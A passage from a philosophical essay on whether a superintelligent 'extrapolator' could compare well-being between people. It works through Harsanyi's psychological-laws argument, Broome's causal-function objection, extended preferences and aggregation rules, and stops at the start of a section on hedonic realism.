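A shared preference is appealing because it would give comparisons a basis that economists of the time could accept. Many of them were *ordinalists*, who hold that a thing is better for someone exactly when that person prefers it, and that preferences are our only evidence about well-being. Ann's preferences about her own life can't be compared with Bo's about his. But people also seem to have *extended preferences*, which are preferences between living one life with one person's characteristics and living another life with another's. If everybody had the same extended preferences, an ordinalist could use them to say that Ann's life with her characteristics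 is better than Bo's life with his.

Rawls reports that Kolm himself called moving the causes into the objects of preference tautological, and Rawls adds that we can always do it. This is some reason for suspicion, because observing Ann's and Bo's choices did not reveal how their utilities compare, and it would be odd if redescribing the same choices did.

### Causes and objects

In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) identifies the mistake. Some variables in a utility function like Harsanyi's stand for the things a person has preferences about, and others stand for the causes of those preferences. Broome calls this a causal function and writes it as U(x; φ), where x stands for the objects of preference and φ for the causes. If a change in x increases U, the person prefers the new x to the old one, but an increase in U from a change in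 φ implies nothing about what anyone prefers, because the function doesn't represent preferences about φ.

In Broome's example, the objects are the amounts of comfort, c, and excitement, e, in someone's life, and the cause is the person's age, t. As people get older they care more about comfort and less about excitement, and this function represents their preferences:

U = (t/100) ln c + (1 − t/100) ln e.

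At 20, comfort has a weight of 0.2 and excitement 0.8. At 80 the weights are the other way round. We could equally well divide U by t/100, which gives

U* = ln c + (100/t − 1) ln e.

At any given age, this multiplies all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, which is 5 at age 20 and 1.25 at age 80. The person's rankings of all combinations of comfort and excitement, and of all lotteries, therefore stay the same. The two functions also imply the same changes in taste with age.

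| | Age 20 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| U, comfort 60 and excitement 40 | **3.77** | **4.01** |
| U, comfort 40 and excitement 60 | 4.01 | 3.77 |
| U*, comfort 60 and excitement 40 | **18.85** | **5.02** |
| U*, comfort 40 and excitement 60 | 20.07 | 4.71 |

Both functions rank the exciting life higher for a 20-year-old and the comfortable life higher for an 80-year-old. Suppose Ann is 20, Bo is 80, and each has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Bo is better off according to U, by 4.01 to 3.77, but Ann is better off according to U*, by 18.85 to 5.02.

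Both functions would fit equally well whether a 20-year-old with more comfort than excitement dreaded getting old, looked forward to it, or never thought about it. So the first pair of numbers is not evidence that old age suits people with that kind of life.

Unit comparisons also depend on which utility function we choose. Suppose a policy would move both Ann and Bo from the comfortable life to the exciting one, so that Ann gains and Bo loses. On U, her gain and his loss are both 0.24, so a utilitarian should be indifferent. On U*, she gains 1.22 and he loses 0.30, so a utilitarian should adopt the policy. If we had multiplied U by t/100 instead of dividing, her gain would have been about 0.05 and his loss about 0.19, so a utilitarian should reject the policy. All three functions describe the same two people, with the same tastes and the same reasons for having them.

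Broome states the general rule. Another function U* represents the same preferences, with the same causes, if and only if

U*(x; φ) = f(U(x; φ), φ),

where f is increasing in its first argument. This means that we can stretch or squeeze the utilities differently for each value of φ, as long as we preserve their order for that value. Someone who wants the numbers to represent preferences among lotteries as well, as Harsanyi did, has less freedom. For that purpose the function has to take the form

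U*(x; φ) = a(φ)U(x; φ) + b(φ),

where a(φ) is always positive. In the example, a is 100/t and b is zero.

This is the same freedom that kept Ann's and Bo's choices from determining k, except that it now applies to each kind of person instead of each individual. Harsanyi's argument shows that all people of the same kind can share a scale, but it doesn't connect the scales for different kinds.

### When a cause is also something people care about

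Nobody is likely to think that U proves that old age has advantages. The mistake is easier to make when something both affects what people want and is itself something they want. Harsanyi's R includes many such things, such as education.

In one version of Broome's example, comfort is addictive, so people give it more weight the more of it they are used to. The weight on comfort is now the current level of comfort divided by 100, instead of t/100. Someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement prefers that life to one with the amounts reversed, while someone living the reversed life prefers theirs. We would like to know which of them is better off.

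One might try to find out by judging each life with the weights that its own level of comfort produces. U then gives 3.93 for both lives. If we divide U by the weight on comfort, as before, the comfortable life gets 6.55 and the exciting one gets 9.83. If we multiply instead, the comfortable life scores higher. Each person's preferences, and the way comfort affects them, are the same in all three cases. The answers differ because we are comparing values from two people's utility functions, and the preferences don't determine how values of one function compare with values of the other.

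The economist Menahem Yaari made a mistake of this kind in a model of addiction. In Broome's simplified version, a person's utility today is yesterday's whisky times today's whisky, plus today's bread. Someone who has 3 units of whisky and 6 of bread today gets 9 if they drank 1 unit yesterday and 15 if they drank 3. Yaari assumed that raising a person's utility at one time, without lowering it at any other, is good for them. On that assumption, drinking more yesterday would make the person better off today. But dividing the utilities by yesterday's whisky leaves today's preferences unchanged and reverses the ranking, since 9 and 15 become 9 and 5. Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

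Broome reconstructs Harsanyi's argument along the same lines. People have extended preferences about conditions of life together with personal characteristics, and these preferences also have causes. If φ lists all the causes, then a single function of the conditions, the characteristics and φ represents everybody's preferences. The function is universal, but the preferences it represents need not be, because it contains a separate ranking for each value of φ.

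People's characteristics need to be mentioned both as objects of their preferences and as causes of them, because the characteristics in the two roles usually differ. When Ann considers what it would be like to be Bo, her preference is about Bo's characteristics but is still partly caused by her own.

V(A, R) has only one place for characteristics. To get it from the longer function, we have to rate Ann's life using the preferences that Ann's characteristics produce and Bo's life using the preferences that Bo's produce, then compare the results, as we did with the two comfort addicts. Broome observes that V could rate Ann's life above Bo's even if everyone in the world would rather have Bo's life and characteristics than Ann's.

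Kolm seems to have thought that once people consider a cause of their preferences as an object of preference, it stops influencing them. Broome calls this "a fantasy". When Ann considers a coffee-drinking childhood, she still does so with preferences that her own childhood gave her. In a chapter for Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Broome imagines that people disagree because they were born under different star signs. Adding star signs to the list of things they have preferences about would give them one more thing to disagree about.

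An extrapolator could get a single ranking by holding φ fixed. For example, it might keep Ann's causes in place and ask how she ranks her own life and Bo's, or how she would choose between chances of becoming each of them. *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond 2013) proposes using choices between such chances to fix both levels and units. These choices connect the scales, but from the chooser's point of view, and Bo might choose differently. Broome thinks Harsanyi sometimes had in mind a privileged point of view, that of someone shaped only by human nature, but there is no such person to model. A machine could delete Ann's upbringing from its simulation, but it would have to substitute another upbringing or simulate someone with none, who would probably have few preferences about things like careers or concerts.

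### A perfect causal model of brains

Suppose an extrapolator has a complete causal model of every human brain. It can predict what each person would choose in any situation, and how those choices would change if the person were older, were better educated or had different genes. It can also run experiments that no psychologist could, such as simulating Ann with Bo's childhood.

None of this would help the machine choose between U and U*. Both functions imply the same preferences for people of every age, and therefore the same change in Ann's preferences if she aged 60 years overnight. The usual way to choose between two theories is to find a case where their predictions differ, but the rule used to make U* from U guarantees that there is no such case. The machine could adopt whichever function is simpler, as Freeman's AI might, but simplicity would be a reason for using one set of numbers,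 not evidence that Bo is better off than Ann.

The principle of unwarranted differentiation doesn't help either, because both U and U* satisfy it. It rules out giving different numbers to two 20-year-olds with the same tastes and way of life. The principle may well solve the metaphysical problem, but the psychological problem is about people who differ, such as the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old.

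So the argument fails between steps 4 and 5. There is a function that gives everyone's utility from their position and characteristics, but infinitely many others fit the same laws equally well. Scientists could discover the laws and still be unable to tell which of these functions is V. Someone could then misjudge k without being wrong about anything in the laws.

The extrapolator could instead pick a quantity in the brain that we can measure in the same units in everyone, such as a firing rate or a hormone level, and scale everyone's utilities to match it. But the extrapolator would need a reason to think this quantity measures how well off people are, and a theory on which utility only represents preferences provides no such reason.

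Broome is sure that comparisons are possible, so he thinks they must rest on something other than preferences. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he treats the result as a refutation of ordinalism.

### If utility is something people feel

Harsanyi could give a good reply. He often writes as though utility were satisfaction, a feeling that people's preferences indicate. If V(A, R) is the amount of satisfaction that a person with characteristics R feels in position A, we can't rescale it differently for people of different ages.

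A person's age affects their height, as it affects their tastes, and we could write a function that gives the average height of people at each age. Multiplying the figure for 20-year-olds by 5 and the figure for 80-year-olds by 1.25 would preserve the order of heights within each age group. But height has an amount as well as an order, so we could show with a tape measure that the new figures are wrong. If satisfaction also has an amount, U and U* are rival hypotheses about it, and at least one of them is false.

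This answers the objection, which applies only if utility merely represents preferences. It also fits some of what Harsanyi wrote. In his 1977 book, he considers how to compare the utility he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat. He says he should ask how much utility he would get from the boat if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. In the chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Broome points out that Harsanyi is estimating a benefit, and that its size can't depend on a preference he hasn't formed yet. In his 1992 paper, Harsanyi says outright that people have a general feeling of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with their lives, and that its level is an empirical variable they can in principle observe by introspection.

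But in the same paper, Harsanyi argues at length against the view that utility is a feeling. Like Nozick, he thinks people want real success and real love, not just the experience of them. Parents who make sacrifices for their children are mainly trying to make the children happy, and any pleasure the parents get from it is secondary. So he can't simply say that whoever feels more satisfied is better off. If Ann is delighted with friends who secretly despise her, her life is going less well by her own standards than her satisfaction suggests.

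Harsanyi's solution is to measure *informed satisfaction*, the level of satisfaction a person would have if their preferences were well informed and they knew all the relevant facts about their life. For Ann, it is roughly how satisfied she would be if she found out about her friends. He calls this a theoretical construct because nobody can observe it by introspection. But an extrapolator could try to calculate it by simulating Ann as she learns the truth and checking how satisfied the simulated Ann is. Yudkowsky wanted such a machine to do something very close to this for other reasons.

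A superintelligence would still have to know what to look for in the simulation. Harsanyi defines satisfaction as the degree to which a person's experiences and circumstances satisfy their preferences, and he says that measuring utility by satisfaction is exactly equivalent to measuring it by preferences. If "degree" means how high someone's life comes in their own ranking, the equivalence holds, but one person's degrees are not comparable with another's. If it means how strong a certain feeling is, the degrees may be comparable, but the equivalence is no longer guaranteed. Two people could each get their third-favorite life, yet one could be thrilled while the other feels almost nothing. To claim that satisfaction is both comparable between people and equivalent to preferences, Harsanyi needs a further law that ties the strength of the feeling to the person's preferences in the same way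 for everybody.

The philosopher R. M. Hare treated the strength of a preference as an experience, which different people could have to different degrees. Broome replies that most preferences come with no experience. He would rather earn £120,000 a year than £119,950, and £119,950 rather than £119,900, but he has no time to feel these preferences. Measuring a person's good would take a huge number of such comparisons. One could instead measure the experiences people have when they get what they prefer, but Broome notes that this would mean giving up the preference theory for hedonism.

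So for V to be a fact that science could discover, Harsanyi must assume that satisfaction has real amounts, on one scale for all human minds. *Hedonic realism* makes a similar claim about pleasure and pain. Harsanyi's assumption is substantial, and nothing in the five steps supports it. In the same volume as Broome's chapter, the economist Robert Sugden writes that nobody has come close to finding such a scale.

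Harsanyi must also assume that people are better off to the extent that they would feel more satisfied if informed, and that a given amount of satisfaction counts equally no matter who feels it. A psychological theory could be complete without including these assumptions, because they are claims about what is good for people.

Rawls makes a similar point in his essay for Sen and Williams. He argues that people who shared Kolm's fundamental preference would be "bare persons", ready to give up any conviction, loyalty or attachment for a life that promised more satisfaction overall. He thinks we can make psychological sense of such people only if we accept hedonism. They could then compare any two lives by their balance of agreeable feeling. Rawls meant this as an objection. Arrow also had misgivings about his own version, writing that reducing people to a list of qualities denies their individuality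 in a deep sense.

Even if satisfaction does have real amounts, psychologists would have to find out how they depend on R, and the evidence Harsanyi mentions is hard to use. The best witnesses are people who have changed from one type into another, such as 80-year-olds, who were all once 20. Suppose Bo, who is 80, says he was better off at 20. He may mean that he would now choose the life he had then, which would tell us about the preferences of an 80-year-old. Or he may be comparing how satisfied he feels with how satisfied he remembers feeling, which is the comparison Harsanyi needs. But that comparison relies on his memory of a feeling he had 60 years ago, and on his using the word "satisfied" for the same amount of satisfaction at both ages.

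## Whether fully informed people would agree on whose life is better

Broome rejected Harsanyi's argument that the same psychological laws give everyone the same extended preferences, but he didn't deny that people have extended preferences. Ann, for example, might rather live as Bo, with his tastes, health and upbringing, than as herself. Perhaps people who knew enough about one another's lives would agree on which lives are better for some other reason. If they did, an extrapolator could use their common ranking to compare Ann with Bo.

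### Preferring to be someone else

Greaves and Lederman introduce the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also be able to rank four alternatives in which she is either herself or Laurence, with that person's preferences, and eats either meat or fish. If she would rather be herself with meat than Laurence with fish, her ranking has the form of a level comparison.

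Unit comparisons require gambles. Return to the case in which Ann prefers outcome x and Bo prefers y. Suppose someone has an even chance of being Ann or Bo and must choose between x and y. If V(x, Ann) is the number this person assigns to being Ann in x, they choose x exactly when

V(x, Ann) − V(y, Ann) > V(y, Bo) − V(x, Bo),

that is, when they think Ann would gain more from x than Bo would lose. Suppose they also rank every gamble over Ann's life as Ann does, and every gamble over Bo's life as Bo does. Their numbers for being Ann must then be Ann's own utilities, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, and likewise for Bo. Dividing Bo's multiplier by Ann's gives k. So a full set of extended preferences contains the exchange rate that ordinary preferences leave out.

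It is less clear what such a preference is about. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. Plausibly Sue could not have been born in the first century BC, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. If so, she is comparing two impossible situations. She can pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor might, but Adler doubts that preferences about fiction tell us much about well-being. Sue might prefer a story in which she becomes a drug addict and dies at 50, just after resolving to quit, over one in which she is a contented accountant who lives to 80, because the first is better drama.

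Greaves and Lederman reply that beliefs raise the same puzzle, and that we have to make sense of it there anyway. The philosopher John Perry described knowing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, but straightening the sack in his own cart only when he realized that he was the one spilling it. He acted because he came to think "I am making a mess", which is different from thinking "John Perry is making a mess", since a man who had forgotten his name could believe one without the other. David Lewis imagined a deluded man, Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume but knows that Heimson isn't Hume. If beliefs can be about who one is, preferences can be too. Makena can have such preferences without being confused about her identity, because people often prefer that something were true when they know it is false, as when someone who knows she will stay ill would prefer to recover.

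This seems enough to make extended preferences intelligible. Sue's taste for the addict's story is a different problem, because she is judging it as a story and not as a life to live through. Defenders of extended preferences count only self-interested preferences.

### Arrow and Binmore

Kenneth Arrow discussed judgments of this kind, which he called *extended sympathy*, in the 1963 edition of his book on social choice and in a 1977 article. Adler quotes a typical wording from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, in which I judge it better to be in your position in one state of society than in somebody else's position in another. Such judgments compare levels, which is enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. Accepting them means admitting that people can have preferences they could never act on, but Arrow thought this was clear anyway. Greaves and Lederman report his example of an incurably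 sick person who would prefer to be well.

*Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), by the game theorist Ken Binmore, opens with Jeremy Bentham's complaint that adding one man's happiness to another's is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. Binmore thinks that if nobody could sensibly compare utilities, rational ethics would have little content. In his books on the social contract, he gives an evolutionary explanation of how people make these comparisons, using what he calls *empathetic preferences*. In his account, people settle everyday questions of fairness, such as who should do the dishes, by asking what they would accept if they didn't know whose place they would have. To answer, they need a rate for trading one person's gains against another's, which they learn from the people around them. Those whose rates get them bad deals tend to copy those who do better. This continues until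 nobody would gain by using a different rate, and by then the members of a society share a standard.

If Binmore is right, an extrapolator could find k by modeling Ann and Bo, as long as they grew up in the same society. But k would be a convention, and another society might have settled on a different rate. Since success in bargaining shaped the rate, it would partly reflect who had more bargaining power.

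The evolutionary history is also open to dispute. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that Binmore assumes people have purely self-regarding preferences, and so has to hold that hunter-gatherers watched one another closely enough to stop free riding. Seabright argues that intuitions about justice would have brought no advantage in a society where monitoring worked that well, which makes it hard to explain why they evolved. *Intraspecific economics* criticizes a related argument, that we can compare utilities because humans evolved to be psychologically similar. Cultural learning was crucial to the evolution of human thinking, so we can't simply assume the similarity. The article still argues that comparisons are sometimes possible, using work on how genes, culture and technology evolve together. None of this gives much reason to expect a single standard for all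 of humanity.

### Asking everyone

An extrapolator wouldn't have to rely on a shared culture. People's behavior would rarely reveal their extended preferences, because nobody can choose to become somebody else, but the machine could ask a model of each person. The most obvious reason to distrust the answers is that people know very little about one another's lives. The machine could address this by showing the model of Ann in great detail what Bo's life is like and correcting her mistakes about it before asking whether she would rather be him. After doing this for everyone, it would look for agreement. Yudkowsky's machine was supposed to act where extrapolated wishes cohere, and here they would have to cohere about whose life is better.

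Broome describes an argument that they would have to. He finds it in Harsanyi and Arrow, interwoven with the argument from psychological laws.

1. If you had all of Bo's characteristics, nothing of your own personality would be left.
2. So how good it would be for you to live Bo's life with Bo's characteristics is just how good that life is for Bo.
3. The same is true of everybody. If having Bo's life and characteristics would be better for you than having Ann's, it would be better for anyone.
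4. One life would be better for you than another exactly when you prefer it.
5. So if you prefer Bo's life to Ann's, everyone must.

Broome accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Bo isn't better off than Ann just because you would rather be him. One might defend the fourth step by saying that getting what you prefer makes your life go better, but the earlier steps use your preference about being Bo to judge how well off Bo is, not how well off you are.

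Alternatively, one might say that rational and well-informed people prefer what is better for them. The argument then shows only that people's rational and well-informed preferences coincide, as Arrow and Harsanyi both acknowledged. That would still be enough for an extrapolator, but Broome doesn't believe it. He would rather be an academic in early 1990s Britain, with an academic's character and conditions, than a financial adviser with an adviser's. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. He recognizes that as an adviser he would not value knowledge as he does now, but he does value it, and an academic has a slight chance of adding to it. The adviser values an opulent life. Neither seems to be missing a fact or reasoning badly.

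Broome suspects that people accept the argument because they assume that a good life consists of one thing, such as happiness, and that every life contains a definite amount of it. If that were true, better information should lead the academic and the adviser to agree. But if life contains several kinds of good, and no scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of another, there may be no answer for them to agree on.

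Greaves and Lederman call it the "Principle of Full Coincidence" that everyone has the same extended preferences, once these are self-interested, rational and fully informed. They reject it with a similar example, also from Broome. Olga values understanding more than high earnings, and Neil does the reverse. Olga would rather be an academic who values academic life than a banker who values money, even when the description of each life includes whatever caused those values. Neil would rather be the banker. Full information can correct a preference that rests on a mistake, like that of the man who leaves home too early for his train. But it is hard to see what Olga could learn about banking that would show it was a mistake to care about understanding.

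The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that Olga can experience Neil's life only by imagining herself transformed into Neil, so she must get the same utility from it as he does. Greaves and Lederman answer that two people can imagine exactly the same thing and react to it differently. An extrapolator could take Olga through every detail of Neil's life, but she would still judge that life by her own values. If the extrapolator replaced her values with Neil's while she judged, the two would agree, but only because both judgments would use Neil's values.

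### Olga, Neil and a trilemma

Perhaps Olga and Neil could at least agree about what is better for each of them separately. Harsanyi's *principle of acceptance* requires everyone to rank Neil's possible lives as Neil does. A preference theorist has good reason to want this principle, because on that theory what is better for Neil depends on what he prefers for himself.

Greaves and Lederman show what can go wrong if people don't comply. To illustrate their pattern, suppose Olga and Neil are the only two people. Neil would be the better researcher and Olga the better banker, and each would keep their own values in either job.

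| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olga's ranking** | Neil as academic | Olga as academic | Olga as banker | Neil as banker |
| **Neil's ranking** | Olga as banker | Neil as banker | Neil as academic | Olga as academic |

Olga has so little regard for a banker's values that, if she had to be Neil, she would want those values frustrated. Neil would want her values frustrated if he had to be Olga. Each person's ranking is consistent. But suppose we respect each person's preferences about their own life and also accept any comparison on which they both agree. Then Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both of them think so. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it. Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both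 of them think so. The combined ranking is circular, with Olga as an academic at both the top and the bottom.

The principle of acceptance would rule out these rankings. Greaves and Lederman argue that a preference theorist faces a trilemma, because every way of dealing with the principle has a serious drawback.

Under the usual, modest idea of what it takes to be rational and informed, Olga and Neil can have the rankings in the table, so the principle of acceptance is false. To escape the circle, we would have to overrule somebody, for example by declaring that Neil is better off as an academic, whatever he prefers. That would give us comparisons, but we would have to give up the theory that people are better off when they get what they prefer for themselves. Respect for other people's choices doesn't support the principle either. Quinn can think that Petra should order whatever she likes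 in a restaurant, and still think that if he were Petra, with all her preferences, he would rather have the fish she doesn't want.

We could also require rational people to rank one life at least as high as another whenever they know it is at least as good. A fully informed Olga knows what is better for Neil, so she has to accept his ranking of his own lives, and the circle disappears. But suppose rational people can still disagree when they compare one person's life with another's. By the same requirement, whenever two of them disagree, neither life is better and they aren't equally good either. That may be right about Olga and Neil, but imagine two people whose lives are alike except that one has had more education. If even one person in a medium-sized country rationally thinks education makes a life worse, we can't say that the educated person is better off. The same goes for health, pleasure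 and achievement, so we could make hardly any comparisons between people's lives.

The remaining option is that informed and rational preferences match the facts about well-being exactly, and so agree with each other. At least one of Olga and Neil is then irrational. On a preference theory, however, those facts depend on what fully informed people prefer, so Olga can't be fully informed until she knows what a fully informed Neil would prefer, and vice versa. What Robert would ideally want may depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he doesn't care about her. People may also have to give up some of their deepest values in order to agree. The theory also becomes circular, because the better life is the one rational people prefer, and rational people are those who prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that a rational agent believes it,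 and then defining rational agents partly as those who believe mathematical truths.

An extrapolator that took this option would have to find a ranking that everyone would hold on learning that everyone else held it, so it could no longer work out what each person wants separately and then compare the results. Many rankings might qualify. On a standard interpretation of such hypotheticals, the right ranking is the one people hold in the possible situation where everyone agrees and as little else as possible differs from the actual situation. But to identify that situation, the extrapolator may need to know whether moving Olga towards Neil's values is a smaller change than moving Neil towards hers, which looks like another comparison between people.

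Greaves and Lederman conclude that preference theorists should look for comparisons elsewhere. They mention the possibility that desires simply have strengths that can be compared between people, as we seem to assume when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Philosophers have hardly explored this view. If it is true, an extrapolator could look for the strengths directly, without having to ask anyone whose life they would rather have.

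### Combining different rankings

If we set the trilemma aside and accept that informed people have different extended preferences, someone has to combine those preferences into one ranking. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, begin with Adler's proposal that one life is at least as good as another exactly when everybody ranks it at least as high. They think any acceptable theory must allow that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, but under Adler's rule one person with an unusual admiration for hardship could veto that judgment.

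It would be worse to count every preference that someone could rationally have, whether or not anyone has it. If rationality requires only consistency, the reverse of any rational ranking is also rational, so for every comparison, some possible person would object.

Greaves and Lederman prove a theorem, closely related to Arrow's, that makes it difficult to find a rule with fewer vetoes. Unlike Arrow, they allow the combined ranking to leave some pairs of lives unranked. They assume that the rule respects unanimous preferences, and that if it ranks one life above a second, and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third. Its ranking of any two lives must depend only on how people rank those two (Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*). It must treat people alike, though it may give Annie's preferences extra weight in comparisons among Annie's own possible lives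 if it does the same for Ben. Finally, it must work for a wide enough variety of preferences. Any such rule gives everybody a veto over every pair of lives to which the last two conditions apply. Using utilities derived from gambles instead of rankings doesn't help, for the same reason that it didn't help with Arrow's theorem.

Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. The most promising rule they discuss is the Kemeny-Young rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees least with people's own rankings. For example, suppose seven people rank three lives.

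| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Academic | Banker | Carpenter |
| 2 | Banker | Carpenter | Academic |
| 2 | Carpenter | Academic | Banker |

For each possible combined ranking, we count the people who disagree with it on each of the three pairs of lives, and add up the counts. The order academic, banker, carpenter scores 8, because two people disagree that the academic's life is better than the banker's, two that the banker's is better than the carpenter's, and four that the academic's is better than the carpenter's. Every other order scores at least 10, so the rule picks this one. It therefore puts the academic above the carpenter, although four of the seven people would rather be the carpenter. If we take the banker off the list, the carpenter ranks first, by four to three.

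It seems odd that having bankers on the list could affect whether an academic is better off than a carpenter. Greaves and Lederman say they know of no positive argument against this in the case of extended preferences. In voting theory, one objection to such rules is that people can manipulate them by misreporting their preferences, but nobody reports preferences here, and an extrapolator could read them from models. Adler disagrees with Greaves and Lederman. He thinks independence is considerably more plausible for comparing lives than for choosing social outcomes, because he can't see what relevant information about people's extended preferences it would exclude. An extrapolator would also need a principle for deciding which possible lives to list. Freeman's zero-one rule had a similar problem in the example where news of an impossible outcome was enough to save Alice.

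Not every rule that violates independence would help. The Borda rule gives each life points for its position in each person's ranking and adds them up. Greaves and Lederman object that anyone willing to rely on positions could use positions in people's ordinary rankings of their own lives, without asking who would rather be whom. They don't endorse the Kemeny-Young rule as it stands either, because it produces only a ranking, and unit comparisons require utilities. They suggest looking for a version that works with utilities, but they don't have one.

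### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler thinks the problem begins with asking people to imagine being someone else. Even if Sue Dean could have been Cleopatra, she might rank lives for reasons that have nothing to do with well-being. If five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, an impartial spectator may not care which of them she would be, since the distribution is the same in any case. But the person with $20,000 is presumably worse off than the one with $100,000. A spectator who thinks wrongdoers should be punished might even prefer being a wrongdoer who goes to prison to being one who escapes punishment.

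Adler therefore bases extended preferences on sympathy, by which he means concern for a person for that person's own sake. To compare two possible outcomes for Cleopatra, such as death from a snakebite after the battle of Actium and life in a Roman prison, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. She doesn't have to imagine having been born in Egypt or defer to Cleopatra's preferences, though Adler offers a version of his account for readers who think she should defer. Someone who cares about a friend may want the friend to be healthy even if the friend would rather have more fun.

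This method doesn't work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler instead has Sue judge which of them is better off, using the same views about what makes a life good that guide her sympathy. He then uses the unanimity rule to combine the spectators' rankings.

But the judgment that Shakespeare is better off is a belief, and Greaves and Lederman think that relying on it gives up the attempt to base comparisons on preferences. It also leaves open what the belief is about. Being better off is plausibly not just a matter of other people thinking you are, though being cool perhaps is. Adler replies that his account is no more viciously circular than an account of color on which an object is red if its surface makes it look red to normal observers. We can find out which things are red by asking people,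 and we can similarly get evidence about well-being from the judgments of people who are well informed and thinking clearly.

The analogy helps most where observers agree. Normal observers rarely disagree about the color of a tomato, but Olga and Neil can know everything about each other's lives and still disagree about which is better. When people agree about colors, we can explain why by studying light and eyes. If all informed spectators agreed that Shakespeare was better off than Cleopatra, an extrapolator would look for the features of the two lives they were responding to, and it might then be able to compare lives by those features without consulting the spectators.

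Adler has an answer to the complaint that unanimity leaves too many lives unranked. If facts about well-being are just facts about what informed spectators converge on, then where they don't converge, there is no fact about whose life is better. This is consistent, but it makes the number of facts depend on how eccentric the most eccentric informed spectator is. Adler himself says other rules are worth investigating.

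Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that Adler's account yields only a ranking of lives, without the strengths of preference that a utilitarian needs. Adler does sketch two ways to get these strengths. Spectators could judge the sizes of gains and losses directly, or we could infer the sizes from the gambles they would accept on someone's behalf, using level comparisons to connect one person's scale to another's. He doesn't choose between them, and he sees a problem with using gambles. Suppose a spectator thinks Cleopatra would benefit exactly as much from moving from a bad outcome to a middling one as from moving from the middling one to a good one. The spectator might still reasonably prefer the middling outcome for certain to an even chance of the other two.

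### Weighing people's views about weights

Extrapolation would presumably remove some disagreement. If Ann thinks Bo hates his job when he loves it, she may change her mind about whose life is better once she finds out. When all informed people give the same answer, the extrapolator can use it without deciding how much weight to give each person.

But suppose Ann and Bo are fully informed, and each accepts the other's preferences about the other's own life. They still disagree about the exchange rate, k. Ann's extended preferences imply that k is 1, and Bo's imply that it is 3. Given their utilities, outcome x has the larger sum when k is below 5/3, so Ann's view favors x and Bo's favors y. Under Adler's rule, the two gains would be incomparable, so the rule would not help a machine that has to choose between x and y.

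The obvious compromise is to combine the two views. As Greaves and Lederman point out, Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums also applies to extended preferences, so if its conditions hold, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of Ann's and Bo's extended utilities. Suppose we simply add them.

| | Ann's gain from x | Bo's gain from y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bo's view | 1 | 1.8 |
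| **Sum** | **2** | **2.4** |
| Bo's view, all numbers divided by 3 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| **Sum with the new numbers** | **1.33** | **1.2** |

With the original numbers, the combined view favors y. Dividing all of Bo's extended utilities by 3 changes none of his preferences, including his preferences about gambles over whom to be, but now the combined view favors x. The original numbers put both views in units of Ann's utility and give a combined exchange rate of 2, while the new ones put both in units of Bo's and give a rate of 1.5. Ann's and Bo's extended preferences don't determine which rate to use.

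So the extrapolator would have two exchange rates for Ann's and Bo's gains, and would need another to combine them. It could ask everyone how to set that one too, much as Yudkowsky's machine would ask extrapolated people what procedure should replace its initial one. If they agreed, the extrapolator could act on their answer, but they might have agreed because the method seemed fair rather than because it correctly measured how much Ann and Bo stood to gain. If they disagreed, it would have to decide how to weigh their answers.

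## Pleasure and pain as quantities shared by all minds

Asking people whose life they would rather live gave the extrapolator more opinions to weigh. It would not need them if every life contained a definite amount of something good. The traditional candidate is pleasure, with pain counting against it. Harsanyi's argument from psychological laws also needed something like this, a feeling that comes in real amounts on one scale for all human minds.

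*Hedonic realism* is the view that pleasure and pain have real amounts, the same in kind for every mind that feels them. On this view, Ann's pleasure at the concert can be twice her pleasure at the film, and it can also be twice Bo's pleasure, because his and hers are amounts of the same thing. If hedonic realism is true, and people are well off to the extent that they feel pleasure and not pain, then the exchange rate k is a fact about Ann and Bo.

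One can accept that pleasure is measurable within a single mind without accepting that it is comparable between minds. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, describe a way to measure one person's pleasure using time, where von Neumann and Morgenstern used chance. If Ann is indifferent between one hour of pleasure as intense as the concert's and two hours as intense as the film's, the concert's pleasure is twice as intense. An episode that lasts no time has no value, which gives her scale a real zero. But the procedure doesn't relate the size of Ann's unit to Bo's, so Skyrms and Narens conclude that adding up different people's pleasure is meaningless.

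They suggest multiplying people's pleasures together instead. If Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 and 3, B wins by 12 to 10. If we multiply Peter's numbers by 100, B still wins, by 1,200 to 1,000, because rescaling can't change which product is larger. They found no sensible way to extend this method to choices that leave some people with net pleasure and others with net pain. Knutsson points out that adding up happiness and suffering requires measuring them on a single additive scale that covers everybody, and doubts that they have enough structure for that.

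### The ant and the boiling water

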